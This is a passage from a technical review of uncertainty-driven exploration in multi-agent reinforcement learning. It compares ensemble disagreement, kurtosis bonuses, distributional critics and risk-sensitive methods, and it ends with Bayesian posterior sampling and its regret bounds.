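The 2025 version adds 11 tasks in which each agent has its own reward, so the agents partly compete. On these tasks, Schäfer and colleagues tested EMAX only with independent DQN, and EMAX raised its final returns by almost 190%.

These totals combine the effects of exploration, training targets and voting. To separate them, Schäfer and colleagues removed one component at a time, but only in one or two tasks each. Replacing the UCB rule with epsilon-greedy lowered returns clearly in foraging but only marginally in a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks. Replacing the averaged targets with a target network for each member lowered returns more consistently. Following a single member instead of the majority vote also lowered returns, even though the networks were the same. The ensemble's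 measure of uncertainty therefore accounts for only part of the improvement, and these tests don't show how large that part is across the 21 tasks.

One experiment tracked the standard deviation of the Q-value estimates in a foraging task with three agents. In states where agents had to cooperate to pick up food, the standard deviation was at first similar for all actions. It rose for the pick-up action once the agents began to succeed some of the time, and fell again when they succeeded reliably. Schäfer and colleagues see this as a useful signal that an action needs coordination. But if the standard deviation reflected only a lack of data, it should have shrunk as attempts accumulated. The rise suggests that it also reflects variation in what teammates do.

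The spread in the estimates can also disappear too soon. If a robot has never lifted at the same time as its partner, the targets for lifting beside the object are all the same, and with enough training the five members converge on them without any data on a joint lift. EMAX works best if the initial disagreement, or luck, leads to a successful joint lift before all the members converge on the value of a failed lift.

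#### How many members

In a warehouse task with four robots, adding EMAX to independent DQN or VDN worked less well with two ensemble members than with five. Eight members did no better than five, and sometimes worse, perhaps because more networks need more data. Training took 27% longer with two members and up to 186% longer with eight. The extra computation alone does not explain the gains, because larger single networks that took as much computation to train as the ensemble performed significantly worse.

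An ensemble of five members may perform well even if it doesn't measure uncertainty precisely. If the estimates behave like random draws from a normal distribution, a standard deviation computed from five of them is typically off by about a third. That is accurate enough for the robot in the example, which only has to detect that the spread for lifting is far larger than the spread for moving. A system that requires a reliable error bound would need a better estimate.

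### Carrying uncertainty back to earlier decisions

A robot approaching the heavy object should account for its uncertainty about the value of lifting it. Whether its Q-values reflect that uncertainty depends on the training targets.

Suppose one more step takes the robot to the object, where its estimators have the values in the table. The step earns no reward, and γ = 0.9. An averaged target uses the higher of the two means, 0.50, so all five estimators learn that the step is worth 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. If the robot has taken this step often, their estimates for it end up agreeing and do not reflect the uncertainty about lifting.

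If each member instead learns from its own estimates, the best values are 0.50, 0.70, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.50. The targets for the step are then 0.45, 0.63, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Three steps away from the object, the spread is still 0.06. A robot that uses the UCB rule with β = 1 would value the step at 0.58 instead of 0.45, so it has an extra reason to approach. Bootstrapped DQN uses a separate target for each head in this way. As Osband and colleagues explain, a single head that overrates an untried action is enough to draw the agent toward it from many steps away.

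Neural networks make this difference less clear because they tend to give similar outputs for similar situations. Some of the spread beside the object may therefore also appear one step earlier even with an averaged target, although the target does not propagate it.

Schäfer and colleagues argue that disagreement in EMAX also encourages agents to seek states where they could coordinate later, because Q-values estimate reward over the rest of the episode. EMAX agents did stay closer to food than agents that explored at random. However, an averaged target still passes the mean value back to earlier steps, so agents that have sometimes succeeded at a joint pick-up have a reason to return even if no uncertainty is passed back.

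Averaging may still be worthwhile despite what it hides. Liang and colleagues found that the benefit of less noisy targets outweighed the loss of this kind of far-sighted exploration. Separate target networks also did worse in the tests of EMAX, but those tests used foraging and landmark-covering tasks, where episodes are short or rewards are frequent. The warehouse tasks, which have 500 steps per episode and give a reward only on delivery, would be a harder test of how far ahead the agents explore.

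#### An equation for uncertainty

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, calculate the uncertainty at each step directly, without an ensemble. An ordinary Q-value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. Their equation treats uncertainty in the same way:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ P̄(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) u(s′, a′)

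Here ν is the local uncertainty about the reward and the next state, P̄ is the average transition probability under the agent's current beliefs, and π is the policy. In full, the local term is

ν(s, a) = Var(μ) + Q²ₘₐₓ Σₛ′ Var(P(s′ | s, a)) / P̄(s′ | s, a)

where μ is the unknown mean reward and Qₘₐₓ is the largest size a Q-value can have. The variances again describe the agent's beliefs. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is never smaller than the variance of the Q-value under those beliefs. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the agent cannot return to the same state within an episode. Including the time step in the state satisfies the second condition.

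The equation adds variances, whereas many earlier methods add a bonus proportional to the standard deviation at every step. Suppose one action leads to a single uncertain reward with variance σ², and another leads to a chain of H independent rewards with variance σ²/H each. After n tries of each action, the uncertainty about both totals is σ²/n, which is what the equation gives. Adding standard deviations gives σ/√n for the first action but σ√(H/n) for the chain. With ten steps, the chain's bonus is more than three times too large, and the agent would have to try the chain ten times as often to make the two bonuses equal. In a simulation where the single reward was the better choice, an agent using the equation learned to prefer it much sooner than one that added bonuses.

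O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced epsilon-greedy exploration in DQN with random choices scaled by a learned estimate of u, which improved performance in 51 of 57 Atari games.

The equation carries back only the uncertainty of actions that the policy takes. Without discounting, the full variance of 0.054 reaches the previous step if the robot's policy is to lift at the object, but almost none does if the policy is to move on. The proof also assumes a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, so u can be too small when a partner is still learning.

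#### Learning value and uncertainty separately

Diaz-Bone and colleagues propose a way to keep the reward estimate steady while still passing uncertainty back to earlier states. They start from a known remedy for ensembles whose members give estimates that are too similar, which is to add a fixed random function g to each member's trainable network. The network learns to cancel g where there are data, and elsewhere the differences between members remain. In ordinary Q-learning, however, this has the same effect as adding γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a) to every reward. Because g is unrelated to the task, the added term is effectively noise, and each update passes it on to earlier states.

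Their method, DEVOTE, uses three networks. The first learns the mean value from rewards alone. The second learns to cancel g in situations the agent has visited, so any remainder indicates that a situation is unfamiliar. The third carries this remainder back from later steps to earlier ones. In a test where a simulated cart has to swing up a pole, the resulting uncertainty estimates identified unfamiliar states better and matched the actual errors more closely than those from ordinary training.

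The signal also changes constantly, because the agent no longer has a reason to visit a place once it has explored it. In a maze without rewards, the exploring networks gradually lost the ability to adapt, and the agent stopped reaching new areas. Periodically moving the networks' weights part of the way toward new random values prevented this. DEVOTE explored more and scored higher than the strong methods it was compared with, but all these tests involved a single agent, without the non-stationarity that other learners add.

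### Subtracting disagreement from targets

A designer can also use disagreement to make an agent more cautious. Q-learning tends to overestimate, because taking the highest of several noisy estimates favors those that happen to be too high, and the error then enters the targets for earlier steps. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, reduce the target when the estimators disagree:

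y = r + γ [ Q_min(s′, a′) − α Q_std(s′, a′) ]

Q_min is the lowest estimate in the ensemble, and α sets the size of the penalty (it is not the learning rate here). The method is called Ensemble Std. With α = 0.2, the value in brackets is 0.05 if the robot lifts next and 0.49 if it moves. The UCB rule with β = 1 gives lifting a value of 0.61. The same disagreement therefore makes lifting the better choice under UCB but a very poor one under Ensemble Std.

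Soffair and Katz added the penalty to TD3 and SAC, two standard methods for controlling simulated robots, and trained each version five times on six movement tasks:

| Penalty α | Average gain over TD3 | Average gain over SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| 0.2 | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 13.1% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 14.0% |

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. With SAC and α = 0.2, the score for making a humanoid stand up rose from 119,000 to 153,000, while the score for a four-legged robot fell from 6,300 to 4,500. With TD3, only the gain at α = 0.1 was statistically significant.

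They also tested the penalty on offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Overestimates are more dangerous there because the agent cannot try new actions and find out that it was wrong. The largest penalty worked best on data from untrained agents, improving scores by 11.8% on average, while the smallest worked best on data from partly trained agents, with a gain of 4.3%.

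The penalty also reduced the ensemble's disagreement during offline training, which Soffair and Katz interpret as lower uncertainty. But the data were fixed, so the agent received no new information about the environment. The ensemble members may instead have agreed more closely because they were fitting lower and steadier targets.

Giving every member the same pessimistic target can also raise some value estimates instead of lowering them. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compared this method, in offline learning, with letting each member learn from its own target and subtracting the standard deviation only at the end. For very wide networks, the paper derived formulas for the total penalty under each method. With separate targets, the algorithm passes the members' differences back through the earlier steps before measuring their spread, which can never be negative.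 With a shared target, it measures the spread at each step and passes the penalties back. Lowering one estimate can raise another because of the way networks generalise, so a penalty in one place can become a bonus somewhere else.

Ghasemipour and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations with randomly generated data and linear models. In 221 of them, the shared target made the estimate higher than it would have been with no pessimism. Their analysis subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, whereas Ensemble Std subtracts it from the minimum, so the result does not carry over exactly. But Ensemble Std also gives all members the same target, so a designer who relies on it for caution should check that the penalties lower the estimates.

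Their own method, MSG, uses separate targets and chooses actions by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It clearly outperformed earlier methods on difficult offline tasks in which a simulated ant must navigate a maze. Approximations of an ensemble that need less computation did not match fully separate networks on the harder tasks. Schäfer and colleagues suggest similar approximations to reduce the computation EMAX needs, but these results suggest that this could make the uncertainty estimates worse, although the evidence comes from single-agent offline learning.

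## When disagreement reflects other agents' randomness

An agent that follows the UCB rule tries actions on which its estimators disagree. This helps if the disagreement comes from something the agent can learn or change. But teammates' random choices also make estimators disagree. Schäfer and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Danino and Shimkin about whether agents should seek out that kind of disagreement.

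### The dispute, premise by premise

Schäfer and colleagues observe that rewards vary where agents need to cooperate, because the same action succeeds or fails depending on what teammates do. Estimators trained on different samples of these rewards keep disagreeing. The UCB rule therefore sends agents back to these situations, where they attempt joint actions more often and so succeed more often. Once the agents always succeed or always fail, the rewards stop varying and the disagreement fades.

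A short calculation shows why the disagreement persists. With a fixed learning rate α, each update replaces a fraction α of the estimate with the newest target, so the estimate never stops moving with the noise. If the targets have variance σ² and each estimator draws its own samples, the variance among estimators settles at

ασ² / (2 − α)

When the two robots beside the heavy object learn with α = 0.1 from the immediate reward alone, the standard deviation for lifting settles at 0.09 if the partner lifts one time in six, 0.11 if it lifts half the time and 0.07 if it lifts nine times out of ten. It is zero if the partner never or always lifts. This fits the rise and fall that Schäfer and colleagues measured in foraging.

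More data does not reduce this disagreement. After a million lifts beside a partner that lifts half the time, the robot has all the data it could need about p, but its estimators still differ by 0.11. The disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but here it also includes aleatoric uncertainty. This can still be useful, because the disagreement can lead both robots to lift more often, which raises p.

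Danino and Shimkin agree that estimators keep disagreeing where rewards vary, but deny that this disagreement reliably indicates an opportunity to cooperate. Exploring agents also get in each other's way, and a larger team causes more variation in places where there is nothing to gain. The main question is therefore how closely varying rewards coincide with opportunities to cooperate. They coincide closely in foraging, because much of the food takes several agents to pick up, but not in a task that Danino and Shimkin built.

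### Two taxis and a noisy road

In this task, two taxis share an 8 × 8 grid with an endless supply of passengers. The first taxi carries a passenger to a handoff cell, and the second takes the passenger on to the destination. Each successful handoff or delivery earns 10. Both taxis have to cross a busy road in the middle, and whenever both are on it, they receive a random penalty from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and scale 8, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. The "penalty" is therefore a gain as often as a loss.

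Each taxi has an actor that chooses actions and an ensemble of critics that estimate Q-values. The critics are tables with random starting values. Danino and Shimkin tracked three common signals: the variance among the critics, the squared distance between their estimates, and how much they disagree in a vote. As training went on, noise on the road increasingly dominated all three. Using variance or disagreement to guide exploration lowered the taxis' reward throughout training. Adding taxis further increased the disagreement on the road, and the same problem appeared with other noise distributions and grids.

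The formula above helps explain this. A Laplace distribution with scale 8 has a variance of 128, so with α = 0.1 the critics' standard deviation on the road settles at 2.6 while another taxi is present. The standard deviation for a handover that earns 10 half the time settles at 1.1. A bonus for disagreement would therefore favor the road even when the signal at the handoff cell is strongest.

Danino and Shimkin attribute the noise to the random policies of agents that explore and learn together. These policies determine when two taxis meet on the road, but the average penalty is zero whether or not they meet. Knowing the other taxi's position would therefore not reduce the variance in the immediate penalty on average, because all of that variance comes from a random draw that the designers built into the environment. The experiment shows convincingly that disagreement can lead agents to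 noisy rewards, but it is weaker evidence about randomness in teammates' choices alone.

### Kurtosis as a replacement for variance

Danino and Shimkin's method, Ensemble-MIX, uses kurtosis, which measures how much of a spread comes from a few extreme values. For N critics whose estimates Qⱼ have the mean Q̄,

kurtosis = [ (1/N) Σⱼ (Qⱼ − Q̄)⁴ ] / [ (1/N) Σⱼ (Qⱼ − Q̄)² ]²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis, which is positive when the tails are heavier than those of a normal distribution.

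Noise should widen the whole spread of the critics' estimates, whereas a real gap in knowledge should leave a few critics far from the rest. Noise on the road should do this because each critic's estimate averages over many past penalties, and averaging brings the errors closer to a normal distribution. The Laplace distribution has a kurtosis of 6, but with α = 0.1 the kurtosis of the resulting estimates is only about 3.3. By contrast, if only one of ten critics has trained on a rare success, such as the robots' first joint lift, its estimate stands far from the other nine.

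To test the idea with neural networks, Danino and Shimkin used a predator-prey task in which agents catch prey by surrounding it. They made all the agents act more randomly by raising the temperature τ of their policies. An agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(z/τ), where z is the logit, the actor's score for that action. If one of two actions has a logit 6 higher than the other's, the agent picks it 95% of the time at τ = 2 but only 73% of the time at τ = 6. Raising the temperature from 2 to 6 increased the variance among the critics by 44% and their kurtosis by only 3.9%.

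However, kurtosis does not change when the critics' estimates spread out proportionally, whether the cause is randomness or ignorance. Multiplying every critic's distance from the mean by 1.2 raises the variance by 44% but leaves the kurtosis unchanged, because the factor cancels. So the experiment shows that kurtosis responds little to extra randomness, but not that it responds to ignorance.

#### Hard cases with ten critics

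A few simple patterns of estimates show what the signal rewards:

| Estimates of the ten critics | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0, one at 1 | 0.09 | 8.1 |
| Eight at 0, two at 1 | 0.16 | 3.3 |
| Seven at 0, three at 1 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| Five at 0, five at 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Nine at 0, one at 0.001 | 0.00000009 | 8.1 |

With ten critics, kurtosis ranges from 1 to 8.1. It ranks the cases in the first four rows in the reverse order of variance. The even split gets the lowest possible score, although half the critics predict certain success for the lift and the other half predict certain failure. The score is highest when one critic differs from the other nine, even if the difference is only a thousandth. Kurtosis stays the same when all the differences shrink a thousandfold, so an agent can receive the same push to explore when the critics almost agree as when they differ widely.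 If all ten agree exactly, kurtosis is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Kurtosis may therefore be best at detecting the start of a discovery. The score is 8.1 when one critic has learned that a joint lift works and falls to 1 by the time five have, although the variance almost triples.

It is also poor at picking out actions that an agent has never tried. In the taxi task, the critics' starting values come from a normal distribution, and ten draws from one have a kurtosis of about 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.75. The noisy road would score about the same, because averaging has made its errors nearly normal too.

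The five estimators from the earlier UCB example show how this could mislead a robot. Their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.7 for lifting and from 0.49 to 0.51 for moving on. The kurtosis is 1.4 for lifting and 2.5 for moving on, so a bonus for kurtosis would favor the action whose value the robot has already estimated well.

### Ensemble-MIX in practice

Ensemble-MIX builds on DOP, an earlier method that divides a central critic into one critic per agent. It replaces each agent's critic with an ensemble of ten and chooses actions as follows:

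1. The actor computes a logit for each action from the agent's history.
2. The algorithm computes the kurtosis of the ten critics' estimates. If the mean excess kurtosis is positive, it shifts the logits to favor uncertain actions. A coefficient β, set to 0.001 in StarCraft, controls the size of the shift.
3. The shifted logits determine the probabilities from which the agent draws its action, with epsilon-greedy exploration on top.
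4. The replay buffer stores these probabilities along with the outcome.

At a temperature of 1, raising one logit by 0.7 doubles that action's odds against every other action. In principle, the condition in step 2 makes exploration selective, because ten estimates from a normal distribution usually have negative excess kurtosis. But the main experiments used raw kurtosis, without subtracting 3. Raw kurtosis is always at least 1, so checking whether it is positive never switches the bonus off. The published results therefore provide little evidence about the more selective version that motivates the method.

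The stored probabilities correct for a mismatch. The data come from the shifted policies, together called μ, while the critics have to evaluate the actors' own policies, π. Ensemble-MIX uses a correction called Retrace, which multiplies the prediction error at step t by

C = Πₗ min( 1, π(aₗ | hₗ) / μ(aₗ | hₗ) )

where the product runs over the joint actions up to that step. Suppose each robot's actor lifts with probability 0.1 and the shift raises this to 0.2. Joint lifts now happen four times as often as they would under the actors' own policies, and each counts for a quarter as much. The cap of 1 prevents a few unlikely actions from getting enormous weights.

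#### StarCraft results

Danino and Shimkin compared Ensemble-MIX with eleven other methods, using seven training runs each. It consistently did best on six standard StarCraft maps. Its lead was largest on MMM2 and MMM3, where a team of healers and two types of fighters faces a larger enemy team. Ensemble-MIX also did well on six maps with sparse rewards. In a version of predator-prey where every capture required four agents, it was the only method that still solved the task as the grid grew.

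On one map, two units fought an enemy across two corridors, and the shorter corridor closed midway through training to test adaptation. Ensemble-MIX adapted fully within 100,000 steps, faster than the other methods.

To isolate the effect of the exploration signal, Danino and Shimkin changed the signal on MMM2 while keeping the rest of the architecture the same:

| Exploration bonus on MMM2 | Win rate |
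|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| Variance | 0.80 |
| Kurtosis | 0.94 |

This is the most direct evidence against following variance. Kurtosis has a substantial advantage, but the gap between variance and no bonus is small. Seven runs with 24 test battles each give 168 battles, so each of those two win rates has a standard error of about 0.03, even before counting differences between training runs. Variance did not help on this map, but it may not have hurt.

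This result does not refute Schäfer and colleagues' finding that a standard-deviation bonus clearly helped in foraging. They used a different learning algorithm, and their tasks gave agents more to gain from seeking out uncertain rewards. Danino and Shimkin did not test EMAX because its code was unreleased, so the two methods have not been compared on the same task. In an appendix, Danino and Shimkin acknowledge that their own ensemble reflects a mixture of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

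### Estimating both kinds of uncertainty

Another option is to have each critic predict the distribution of returns instead of only the mean. Such critics usually predict quantiles of the return, such as the 0.1 quantile, which is the value that one return in ten falls below.

Jiang and colleagues use an ensemble of these critics in a method called EDE. Let θᵢⱼ be critic i's estimate of quantile j, with M critics and N quantiles. Let θ̄ⱼ be the average over critics for quantile j, and let Q be the average of all the estimates. Then

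epistemic = (1/NM) Σⱼ Σᵢ (θᵢⱼ − θ̄ⱼ)²

aleatoric = (1/N) Σⱼ (θ̄ⱼ − Q)²

Suppose each critic predicts two equally likely outcomes for lifting. If every critic predicts 0 and 1, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If half the critics predict 0 for both outcomes and the other half predict 1 for both, the epistemic part is 0.25 and the aleatoric part is 0. If ordinary critics had averaged out the noise perfectly, they would disagree only in the second case. Distributional critics have the advantage of also estimating how large the noise is.

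EDE's split differs slightly from the one in the law of total variance. Suppose half the critics predict 0.5 and 0.5 for two quantiles, and the other half predict 0 and 1. All the critics predict the same mean, so the epistemic part under the law of total variance is zero. But EDE's epistemic part is 0.06, because their predictions differ in how random the outcome is.

EDE applies the UCB rule to the epistemic part alone. Jiang and colleagues tested it on Procgen, a set of video games in which a program generates new levels. EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the distributional version of DQN that EDE builds on. Exploring with the total uncertainty did significantly worse on unseen levels than exploring with the epistemic part. Bootstrapped DQN and a UCB version of DQN, neither of which separates the two parts, did worse than plain DQN.

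These results support Danino and Shimkin's general concern, but they come from single-agent experiments. A hidden difference between levels makes returns vary much as a teammate's hidden policy would. Unlike a game level, however, a teammate can adapt, so variation in a teammate's behavior can offer a chance of better cooperation that variation between levels cannot. Fixed learning rates also make quantile estimates fluctuate, so the epistemic term can still include some noise.

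Disagreement can also be too low when all the critics share an outdated belief. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add the squared distance between the average estimate and the latest target, δ², to the epistemic part E. They use this sum to decide which past steps an agent should replay, giving each step the priority

½ log( 1 + (δ² + E) / A )

where A is the aleatoric part. Dividing by A lowers the priority of steps whose outcomes are mostly noise. In a test with five options that all paid the same on average, the usual rule, which replays the steps with the largest prediction errors, spent too much time on the noisiest options. The new priority led to more accurate estimates. It also raised the median score across 57 Atari games.

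For a robot whose partner changes, the added distance could matter a great deal. Suppose all the critics have learned that the partner lifts one time in six, and it now lifts nine times out of ten. Their disagreement E may be zero, but the average ratio of δ² to A is about 4.5, compared with about 1 when the partner's behaviour matches what the critics have learned. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues did not test this in a multi-agent task, and they used the formula to choose data for replay, not actions.

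### Separating teammates from the environment

Critics that receive the joint action during centralised training do not have to treat the partner's choice as noise. An ensemble of such critics could still disagree about an untried joint lift after a thousand failed lone lifts. In the taxi task, though, the penalty would still be random.

The disadvantage is that there is less data for each joint action. In 3,600 random steps, each of a robot's own six actions occurs about 600 times, but each of the 36 joint actions occurs only about 100 times. With ten agents, most joint actions would never occur. The critics would then have to generalise from other joint actions, and they might agree on a value despite having no direct data for it.

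*Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2022) separates the sources of randomness differently. Its method, DRIMA, has one risk setting for teammates' random actions and another for random transitions and rewards. An agent can then be optimistic about teammates, who may adapt to it, and neutral about the environment, which will not adapt.

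Suppose the partner lifts one time in six and someone bolts the object down in half of all episodes. A neutral robot values lifting at 1/6 × 1/2, or about 0.08. A robot that assumes its partner will cooperate, but not that the object is loose, values it at 0.5. A robot that assumes both would value lifting at 1 and could waste much of its time on bolted objects.

Son, Kim and colleagues explain in their *DRIMA* slides that the method does this with two estimators. One learns the value of the joint action and handles the environment's risk. The other, guided by the first, combines the agents' own values and handles the risk from teammates. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this adds a setting for the designer to choose, compared with DFAC, an earlier distributional method that has only one risk level.

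In Son and colleagues' StarCraft tests, DRIMA performed significantly better than earlier methods, both on maps where agents explored heavily during training and on maps where they could easily settle for a poor joint policy. It also performed well when some teammates acted randomly or adversarially during testing. These results give some support to Schäfer and colleagues' view that agents should treat variation caused by teammates differently from other noise, because teammates can learn to cooperate.

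But separate risk settings create their own coordination problem. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023) prove in *RiskQ* that DRIMA does not guarantee that the agents' individual choices form the best joint choice when agents judge actions by the average of their worst outcomes. Risk measures make this difficult because the measure of a sum generally differs from the sum of the individual measures. For example, suppose two independent quantities are each 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Each has a median of 0, but their sum is 0 only 36% of the time, so its median is 1.

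RiskQ avoids this by building each quantile of the team's return from the same quantile of each agent's:

θₜₒₜ(ω) = Σᵢ kᵢ θᵢ(ω), with kᵢ ≥ 0

where ω is the quantile's probability and kᵢ is a learned weight. If all agents use the same risk measure, each can maximise its own value and still contribute to the best joint choice. This covers percentiles and weighted averages of quantiles. The cost is that the formula combines one agent's bad outcomes only with the other agents' bad outcomes, although in reality they may be independent.

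Shen and colleagues tested RiskQ in a game where one car follows another and speeding can cause a crash. RiskQ earned more reward than the other methods and learned to avoid crashes entirely. It also did best on a StarCraft map where one teammate acted at random half the time during testing. Performance fell sharply when about half the agents used a different risk measure from the rest. Danino and Shimkin later found that Ensemble-MIX earned more reward in the car game, and that RiskQ came second on four of their six standard StarCraft maps.

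Neither DRIMA nor RiskQ measures a lack of knowledge. If the robots have only ever lifted alone, the predicted return distribution contains only zeros. Being optimistic about that distribution still gives a value of 0, even though a joint lift would succeed. To find out what they have not tried, the robots would need another signal, such as disagreement among several return distributions.

### An experiment that could decide the dispute

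A decisive test would vary three things independently: how randomly teammates act, how much noise the environment adds, and whether varying rewards indicate a chance to cooperate. The robots' task could provide all three. Cooperating on the heavy object would earn rewards. At a narrow junction elsewhere, rewards would vary because the robots blocked each other, but there would be no joint action worth learning. The designer could then add random rewards at either place.

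Every version should use the same learning algorithm, number of critics and training targets, and differ only in the exploration bonus. The candidates would be no bonus, the standard deviation, raw and excess kurtosis, the epistemic part from distributional critics, and disagreement among critics that see the joint action. Researchers would have to tune the size of each bonus separately because, with ten critics, raw kurtosis always lies between 1 and 8.1, whereas the standard deviation doubles if all rewards double.

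Researchers should also test the measure of epistemic uncertainty separately from the team's performance. At several points in training, they could freeze the agents' policies, collect more data on selected actions and check how much the critics' errors shrink. A good measure should predict which actions' errors shrink most. The team's reward would show whether the exploration bonus helps in practice, but the bonus might help even if it measures epistemic uncertainty badly.

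The most informative condition would have no environmental noise, so that all the randomness came from the agents' choices. If a standard-deviation bonus still did worse than no bonus even at the heavy object, that would be strong evidence for Danino and Shimkin's position. If it helped there and failed only at the junction or when the environment added noise, Schäfer and colleagues would be right about tasks like foraging, and designers would have to choose the signal to suit the task.

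## Bayesian posteriors over an unknown game

The disagreement in an ensemble depends on its starting weights, its learning rate and the noise in its targets, so it is hard to say how much of it reflects ignorance. A Bayesian agent starts instead with an explicit prior, a probability distribution over the games it might be playing. A game here means the transition probabilities and rewards for every state s and joint action a. As data arrive, the agent updates the prior by Bayes' rule:

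P(M | data) ∝ P(M) × Πₜ P_M(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Each candidate game M gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the agent's observations. The spread of the resulting posterior is the agent's epistemic uncertainty, given the chosen prior.

Because the formula conditions on the joint action, old data stay valid when partners are also learning and change their policies. Predicting a partner's next action requires a separate prior over partners' policies.

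### Counting the outcomes of one joint action

Suppose that when two robots both lift a heavy object, it can rise, stay put or tip over. The usual prior for the unknown probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one number αᵢ per outcome. These numbers work like counts of imaginary earlier observations, and each new observation adds 1 to the count for its outcome. If α₀ is the sum of the counts, the probability of outcome i has mean αᵢ/α₀ and variance αᵢ(α₀ − αᵢ) / [α₀²(α₀ + 1)].

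| Joint lifts so far | Counts (rise, stay, tip) | Estimated chance of rising | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 6, of which 4 rose | 5, 2, 2 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 60, of which 40 rose | 41, 11, 11 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

The posterior counts each observation once, whereas an ensemble's spread shrinks every time the algorithm replays the same step. If the prior treats joint actions as unrelated, a thousand lone lifts don't change the first row of the table, so the robots' uncertainty about lifting together remains as high as before.

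Learning about rewards works in a similar way. If the prior for a mean reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, then observing a single reward of 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.5 and halves the variance.

### A posterior over functions

Counting fails when states or actions are continuous, such as the heights at which the robots grip the object. A Gaussian process handles this case with a posterior over whole functions. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs should be related. Here an input x can contain the state and the joint action. If the prior mean is zero, and the agent has seen outcomes y at n inputs with noise variance σ², then

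mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, I is the identity matrix, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each observed input.

After one observation, y = 1, with σ² = 0.1 and k(x, x) = 1, the posterior at the observed input has mean 0.91 and variance 0.09. At an input whose kernel value with the observed one is 0.6, the mean is 0.55 and the variance is 0.67. Far away, where the kernel value is 0, the posterior equals the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1.

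The outcomes y do not appear in the variance formula, so a surprising result changes the prediction without raising the stated uncertainty, unless the designer refits the kernel. Computation is another limit, because standard methods for inverting the matrix take time proportional to n³.

### Posterior sampling with one agent

A posterior does not by itself tell an agent what to do. The simplest rule is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, which Strens proposed for reinforcement learning in 2000. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave it one of the first performance guarantees for a method not based on optimism. In each episode, the agent does the following:

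1. Draw one model of the environment at random from the posterior.
2. Compute the policy that would be best if that model were true.
3. Follow this policy for the whole episode.
4. Update the posterior with what happened.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with following the best policy throughout. Given the data, the true model and the sampled model have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both on average. Expected regret therefore equals the expected total gap between what the chosen policies would earn in the sampled models and what they earn in reality. If the gap is large, the agent is following a policy whose results it predicts badly, and following it provides the data needed to improve those predictions.

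For problems with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, Osband, Van Roy and Russo bounded the expected regret of posterior sampling by a multiple of S√(AH³K), ignoring logarithms. Whether it does better than this remained open for years. Goo and Hong (2026) proved a bound with leading term √(SAH³K) in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. This is smaller by a factor of √S, which is nine with 81 states. No algorithm can achieve a better rate across all problems in which the rules may differ from step to step. Their proof also allows any correlations in the prior, so the agent may believe, for instance, that if one object is bolted down, the others probably are too.

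All these bounds hold on average over the prior, so, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, the agent may still learn slowly in particular hard environments. If the average regret is R, an environment with a prior probability of 1% could have regret up to 100R. Some modified versions add optimism to get worst-case guarantees.

### Two players who each sample a game

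Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, extended the method to two opponents, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The best policy now depends on what the opponent does, so each player looks for an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In each episode:

1. Both players update the same posterior, since both see all states, actions and rewards.
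2. Each player independently draws its own game from the posterior.
3. Each solves its sampled game for an equilibrium, working backwards from the last step. At every state this takes a small linear program.
4. Each plays only its own half of the equilibrium it found.

Let J_M(μ, ν) be player 1's expected total reward in game M when player 1 follows policy μ and player 2 follows ν. M* is the true game, (μ*, ν*) is an equilibrium of it, and (μₖ, νₖ) are the policies the players use in episode k. Player 1's regret is

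Regret(K) = Σₖ [ J_M*(μ*, ν*) − J_M*(μₖ, νₖ) ]

Yueh and colleagues prove that

E[Regret(K)] ≤ 37 H S √( A B H K log(S A B H K) )

where A and B are the numbers of actions available to players 1 and 2, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound grows with √K, so the bound on average regret per episode roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

#### Why the opponent can do anything

The bound holds even if player 2 uses a completely different learning algorithm. As with one agent, the sampled and true games have the same equilibrium value on average. Player 1's expected regret in an episode is therefore the equilibrium value of its sampled game Mₖ minus what it actually earns. Player 1's policy μₖ is half of an equilibrium of Mₖ, so in that game an opponent who plays anything but the other half can only leave player 1's reward unchanged or raise it. It follows that the expected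 regret in the episode is at most

E[ J_Mₖ(μₖ, νₖ) − J_M*(μₖ, νₖ) ]

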